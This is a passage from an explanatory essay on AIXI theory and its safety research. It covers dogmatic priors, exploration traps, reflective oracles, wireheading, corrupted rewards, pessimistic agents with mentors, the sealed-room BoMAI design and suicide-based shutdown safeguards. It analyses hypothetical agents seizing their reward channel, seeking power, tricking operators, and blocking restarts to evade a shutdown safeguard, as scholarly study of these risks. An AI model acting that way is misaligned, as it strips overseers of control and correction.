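Adding a third environment to the small case shows how. In it, A still gives a reward of 1, but taking B even once means zero reward for ever. This trap has a weight of 0.5, and the original two environments have weights of 0.4 and 0.1. With m steps left, trying B first is now worth 0.4(m − 1) + 0.1 × 3m, or 0.7m − 0.4. Always taking A is worth m, which is more however many steps are left. And since A gives a reward of 1 in all three environments, taking it provides no evidence about which one is real. So the agent never tries B, even if B would have tripled its reward.

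Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI with almost any behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy and any small threshold. The prior puts nearly all its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once it deviates. A smaller threshold requires more weight on that world. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected reward stays above the threshold. The prior is still formally universal because it gives some weight to every computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, extends the result to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself.

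AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the lowest possible value on a Legg-Hutter measure that uses a different machine. With some choices of machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the highest possible value.

The result also removed much of the earlier case for calling AIXI optimal. In 2012 Hutter cited its Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that *every* policy has this property when all computable environments are allowed, because wherever a rival policy acts differently, some environment rewards the original action forever and punishes the rival's. A stronger property holds in some narrower classes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) restates Hutter's theorem that if any policy can eventually reach the best possible performance throughout a class,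 AIXI for that class does too. The theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy can do this there.

One reply is that dogmatic machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is harder to say what makes a machine natural. Hutter's suggested limit of 100,000 bits for the interpreter may not exclude dogmatic machines, because describing one takes little more than describing an ordinary machine plus the protected policy. A machine that protects "do nothing" could well fall within the limit. Requiring a short interpreter in the other direction doesn't help much either, because with a threshold of one in a thousand, ten bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one.

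The alternative is to change how the agent explores. The interview spends nine minutes on other agents, including one based on Thompson sampling. This agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. In the case with the trap, each draw has a one-in-ten chance of picking the environment where B gives a reward of 3. Taking A doesn't change the weights, so that chance stays the same and the agent will eventually try B. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in any environment from a countable class.

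That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it after losing everything. If the trap is real, the agent will eventually take B, and from then on it counts as optimal because no policy could earn anything. Leike and Hutter raise this problem for asymptotic optimality in general, and note that BayesExp, another agent with a similar guarantee, has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, would probably lose a lot of reward or be very dangerous. A Thompson sampler will try a potentially disastrous action if its prior gives some weight to that action bringing a large reward, whereas AIXI with a pessimistic prior may miss such a reward. The 2016 paper's stronger result, that total losses grow more slowly than time, requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

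### Agents that contain each other

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI in it. Nguyen and Hutter spend five minutes on this gap, which is called the grain of truth problem. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to what the other agents actually do.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why this is hard. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. If each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other defects, then always defect", the best response to any mixture of these is another policy of the same form. Each player's actual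 policy is therefore among those the other considers. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider. Adding that response changes what the best response is, and so on. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

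The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that tells a program whether another program will output 1 with probability greater than some number p. The other program may consult the oracle too. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that this could lead to a version of the liar's paradox, in which a program queries the oracle about which output it is itself more likely to give and then gives the other one. The oracle avoids this because it can answer at random when the probability is exactly p. In this case it answers with a fair coin flip, so the program outputs 1 half the time and there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains all the computable ones and the Bayes-optimal responses to the class. The oracle is not computable, but a program can approximate it ever more closely.

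The episode's chapter list says that a positive solution guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This holds, up to an arbitrarily small margin, if the agents know their environment and are uncertain only about each other. If they must also learn the environment, Bayes-optimal agents can again explore too little to converge. Leike and colleagues get convergence in that case with Thompson sampling.

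*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Hutter, goes further and puts the agent inside its own model. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain it. Reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth. Suppose such an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice can't affect what the copy does. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice and cooperates. The paper also shows that a simplicity prior favours universes that contain similar agents, since one piece of code can describe several of them.

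This is in tension with the example of the doctors' records, where treating one's own action as evidence was the mistake. The cases differ in whether the correlation survives when the agent itself chooses. A copy that runs the same code will still make the same choice as the agent, but a model that prescribes without having seen the test result breaks the link between prescription and test. An embedded agent has to distinguish these cases in its predictions, and it can do so only if it has learned how its own choices come about.

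### Approximations

Anyone who wants to run something like AIXI has to replace both the sum over all programs and the search through all futures. Hutter's early version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs but remains far too slow. Brute-force calculation is feasible for tiny games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The interview lists three narrower choices of model. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In context tree weighting, the exact method that the largest transformers matched, it can depend on a longer stretch of recent history. The agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* combined this predictor with a search that samples promising futures instead of examining them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error alone, without being given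 the rules. In 2012, Hutter called the result a practical breakthrough and hoped that one such algorithm would learn hundreds of arcade games.

Language models are the third choice. If training on enough varied text produces something close to a universal predictor, AIXI's recipe suggests adding explicit planning on top. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the view that current methods could reach ASI. They call the arguments incomplete and leave open how closely today's agent software follows the recipe. They acknowledge that AIXI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

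Kim and Lee removed the planning and the model of the environment in February 2026. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only the total reward that will follow each available action over a fixed number of steps. It learns to do this by Bayesian prediction from its own history, to which it adds the totals that followed past actions once they are known. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. These random choices let AIQI, in any environment its prior covers, eventually reach and stay within a chosen margin of the best possible performance. AIXI can't do this, because every deterministic policy fails this standard in some environment if the margin is below a quarter of the reward scale.

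The exploration can be very rare. With a margin of 0.1 and a planning horizon of about 100 steps, the proof calls for at most one random action in 10,000. But as with Thompson sampling, the guarantee still allows the agent to fall into a trap, and one random step can be enough. The guarantee also requires a grain of truth, because AIQI's rewards depend on its own future behaviour. Kim and Lee use reflective oracles to provide one. AIQI can fail too when it learns from another agent's history, because it predicts how well an action turned out for that agent, which may be a poor guide to what a better agent could do next. AIXI models the environment separately from the policy, so it can use the same history to plan a course of action that nobody in it tried.

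## Safety questions for an idealized agent

Six months after the interview, Hutter gave a keynote titled "ASI Safety via AIXI". He argued for studying safety on AIXI, even though nobody can build it, because an equation defines its behaviour and mathematicians can prove things about it. Arguments about superintelligence usually concern undefined systems, so it is hard to tell whether their conclusions follow. Hutter called AIXI the first, and possibly still the only, model of superintelligence precise enough for this kind of analysis. He also wanted to keep the agent itself safe, partly because such a system might one day be conscious. The 2024 textbook has a chapter on safety too, and Hutter and colleagues end the book by discussing whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what might follow.

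Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter, writes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. This matters more for proofs that an idealized agent behaves well, since they don't yet cover its approximations, which can still fail badly in rare worlds. A proof that a perfect learner misbehaves still shows that better learning alone won't fix the problem.

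### Wireheading

AIXI receives its reward as a number. Its designers want the number to reflect how well it does some task, but the formula only adds the numbers. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on each of the next 100 steps, or 60 in total. Seizing the reward signal earns nothing for 10 steps and then the maximum of 1 on each of the remaining 90. If a failed attempt means no reward, the agent should try it whenever it puts the chance of success above two-thirds.

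This is called wireheading. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes the 1950s experiments that the name recalls, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains and neglected even to eat. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe wireheading as the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) adds that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward.

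Much weaker agents can also collect reward without doing the task. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat the boat and the wireheading agent as cases of one problem, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward.

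Hutter conjectures that a wireheading agent would go on protecting itself and gathering resources, although the rats' behavior suggests it might be harmless because it would lose interest in everything else. In the keynote he invited ambitious PhD students to prove or disprove the conjecture. A simple argument supports it. Once an agent receives the maximum reward at every step, it can collect more only by lasting longer. An agent with a 1% risk of shutdown on each step can expect about 100 more steps, and cutting the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 1,000. Unlike the rats, a good planner would foresee starvation. But an agent that can rewrite itself might settle into a trivial loop that needs almost no resources. AIXI's formula doesn't cover this case because it doesn't allow the agent to change its own goals, and the conjecture remains open.

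### Less rigid optimization

Without further assumptions, no agent can learn to tell corrupt rewards from true ones. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every world with a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. For example, a household robot might get full reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. From the rewards alone, it can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

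Optimizing less hard helps when corrupt states are rare and good ones are plentiful. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. Suppose that at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. Under the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues, about 32 or more states exceed the threshold, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%. Any other choice gives a true reward of at least 0.968. On average, the agent's reward per step is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, whereas an agent that chooses the state with the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the reward available.

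The proof also assumes that the environment contains no traps and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. These assumptions fit the shower example much better than a takeover. An agent that has to visit every state will visit the one where it controls its own reward, and the proof relies on it leaving again. Everitt and colleagues also point out that if the agent chooses at random among plans instead of states, and many plans lead to the same corrupt state, most of the high-scoring plans may be bad.

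Better data can help more than randomness. A robot that can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower doesn't have to rely on the sensor that the shower has damaged. It can work out every true reward if reports on each state come from a place known to be safe. It can also do this if the reports on each state come from more than twice as many places as can be corrupt, because most of the reports will then be correct.

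### Pessimism and a mentor

AIXI averages over all its hypotheses. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) instead ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a chosen share of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst case across those hypotheses is best.

In the earlier example with a trap, action A always gives a reward of 1, while B may give 3 or end all reward forever. At 95% pessimism, the agent considers all three of the example's environments, so B's worst case is the trap and the agent takes A. On its own, it would never find out whether B was better.

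This is why the agent has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Before acting, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. If the mentor's expected reward in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. So the agent may hand over the decision if it draws the environment where B gives 3 and a model in which the mentor takes B. If the actual mentor knows that B is a trap, they will not take it, whereas a Thompson sampler makes a similar draw but then tries B itself.

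Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help with a probability that falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, never be the first to cause a given kind of event. This second result is attractive mainly because the designers don't need to know how to describe the event, and nobody can list every disaster in advance.

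The guarantee requires that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it receives stay above some positive minimum. It stops applying to an event once that event has happened, so if the mentor makes a mistake, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent repeating it. It also treats good and bad events alike, so an agent pessimistic enough never to cause an unprecedented disaster will also hold back from unprecedented benefits of similar complexity. The calculation is intractable, and Cohen and Hutter say only that practical approximations may preserve the results.

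### Short horizons in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to seek power. Their design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back observations and rewards. It maximizes only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any steps left. By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are settled, so seizing power outside would not increase them.

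However, the rewards are fixed only as numbers stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI might suspect that the stored number is what counts as its reward, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past data can't refute this hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalizes hypotheses for the memory they need *during* an episode. Under the true hypothesis, updates to the outside world can be computed after the episode ends, while a hypothesis in which outside events affect the current rewards requires tracking those events during the episode.

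The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true hypothesis. The empirical evidence offered for this is thin. Among the better-performing agents on a 2019 leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as the penalty increases. The proof doesn't establish when this happens, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* offers only informal arguments about what happens before then.

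BoMAI is no more practical to compute than AIXI. Its usefulness also depends on how well the operator can judge its answers, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, even if they contain errors the operator can't detect. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier answer. They don't consider deception a dangerous failure here, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works. This seems optimistic if someone acts on a bad answer outside the room before anyone finds the flaw.

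### Death as zero reward

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. The probabilities of all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. They prove that a reward maximizer treats death exactly like a state with zero reward forever.

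A dead agent receives zero reward, which can be better or worse than carrying on. An agent that expects −0.3 on each of its ten remaining steps expects a total of −3, so it prefers to stop. Adding 1 to every reward raises that total to +7, so the agent avoids stopping. Adding a constant normally doesn't change what an agent does, because every option gains the same amount, but here stopping gains nothing because a dead agent doesn't receive the extra reward.

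Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will take an action leading to certain death whenever one is available, if all rewards are negative. If rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids such actions as long as some alternative has a value above zero.

AIXI has to learn its environment, and its own survival biases what it learns. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe world and to an otherwise identical one with a 10% risk of death on each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky world a weight of about 11%, even if that world is the real one. An agent that avoids risks, such as jumping off a cliff, doesn't get this false reassurance because it has no evidence that it would survive them.

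In the keynote, Hutter presented negative rewards as a possible safeguard. An agent too weak to end its own existence does its task to make the rewards less negative. Once it becomes capable enough, it ends its existence instead of improving itself further. Other tripwire proposals need an explicit condition for shutdown, which a clever agent might get around, whereas this agent has an incentive to shut down. Martin and colleagues call their version tentative. They note that a suicidal agent is itself a risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself is a significant challenge.

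The forum post *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?* objects that such an agent could still have a reason to seize power. People built it to do work, so they may keep it running or start it again. With the same numbers as before, if people restart the agent after one step, stopping raises its total by only 0.3, to −2.7. If it could spend three steps making a restart impossible and then stop, its total would be −0.9. The writer disclaims expertise, but the objection is sound, because the theorem is about permanent death, not a shutdown that people can reverse. The safeguard would need an easy, irreversible way to stop, which the owners of an expensive system have little reason to provide. The writer also doubts that such agents could compete with commercial models. A system that switches itself off also doesn't prevent another developer from building one that keeps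 running.

### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain a common criticism of AIXI by comparing it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't live inside the game. AIXI plans as if nothing in the world could overwrite its policy. It can learn that some action is followed by low reward or by no percepts at all. But it can't represent damage to its hardware that makes it choose worse actions afterwards, because it plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step.

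A second paper by Wyeth and Hutter, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), questions whether missing probability represents AIXI's complete destruction. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may simply have failed as a predictor. They consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, and they study a way of valuing outcomes that amounts to planning for the worst.

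This changes the shutdown example. If no reward can be lower than −1, the worst case after an action that leads to silence is −10 over ten steps, so the agent that expects −3 carries on. After 1 is added to every reward, it compares 0 with +7 and still carries on. Adding a constant no longer changes the choice, and the agent with negative rewards has no reason to stop. Hutter's safeguard therefore depends on an interpretation of the mathematics that he and Wyeth now regard as optional.

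The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions with the same universal mixture it uses to predict its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter show that it can fail even in a world where each percept simply copies the last action, if an adversary picks the actions. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 fixes this for every deterministic environment. Nobody knows whether the agent itself would ever choose the action sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, which were used to solve the grain of truth problem. But that version has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

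In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts that the objections are strong but argues that they may matter less if AI keeps improving gradually. Pretrained networks are close to the theory's black-box predictors, and their later training uses rewards. Self-improvement currently looks more like faster software engineering than like an agent rewriting its own mind. This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a model of how current systems learn, but it is less convincing about damage, because an agent with access to the computer it runs on can break something there even if AI improves gradually.

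A reader of the essay raises the separate problem that AIXI pursues reward by definition, while a trained network might learn to pursue something else that only coincided with reward during training. Wyeth replies that a network capable enough to be dangerous must generalize well, and that if its goals changed on some arbitrary date, one might expect its abilities to break down too. But a system's goals can change while its abilities remain, since it can keep an accurate picture of the world and use it for a different end. Wyeth is unsure whether the problem is real, but warns against proceeding as if it weren't.
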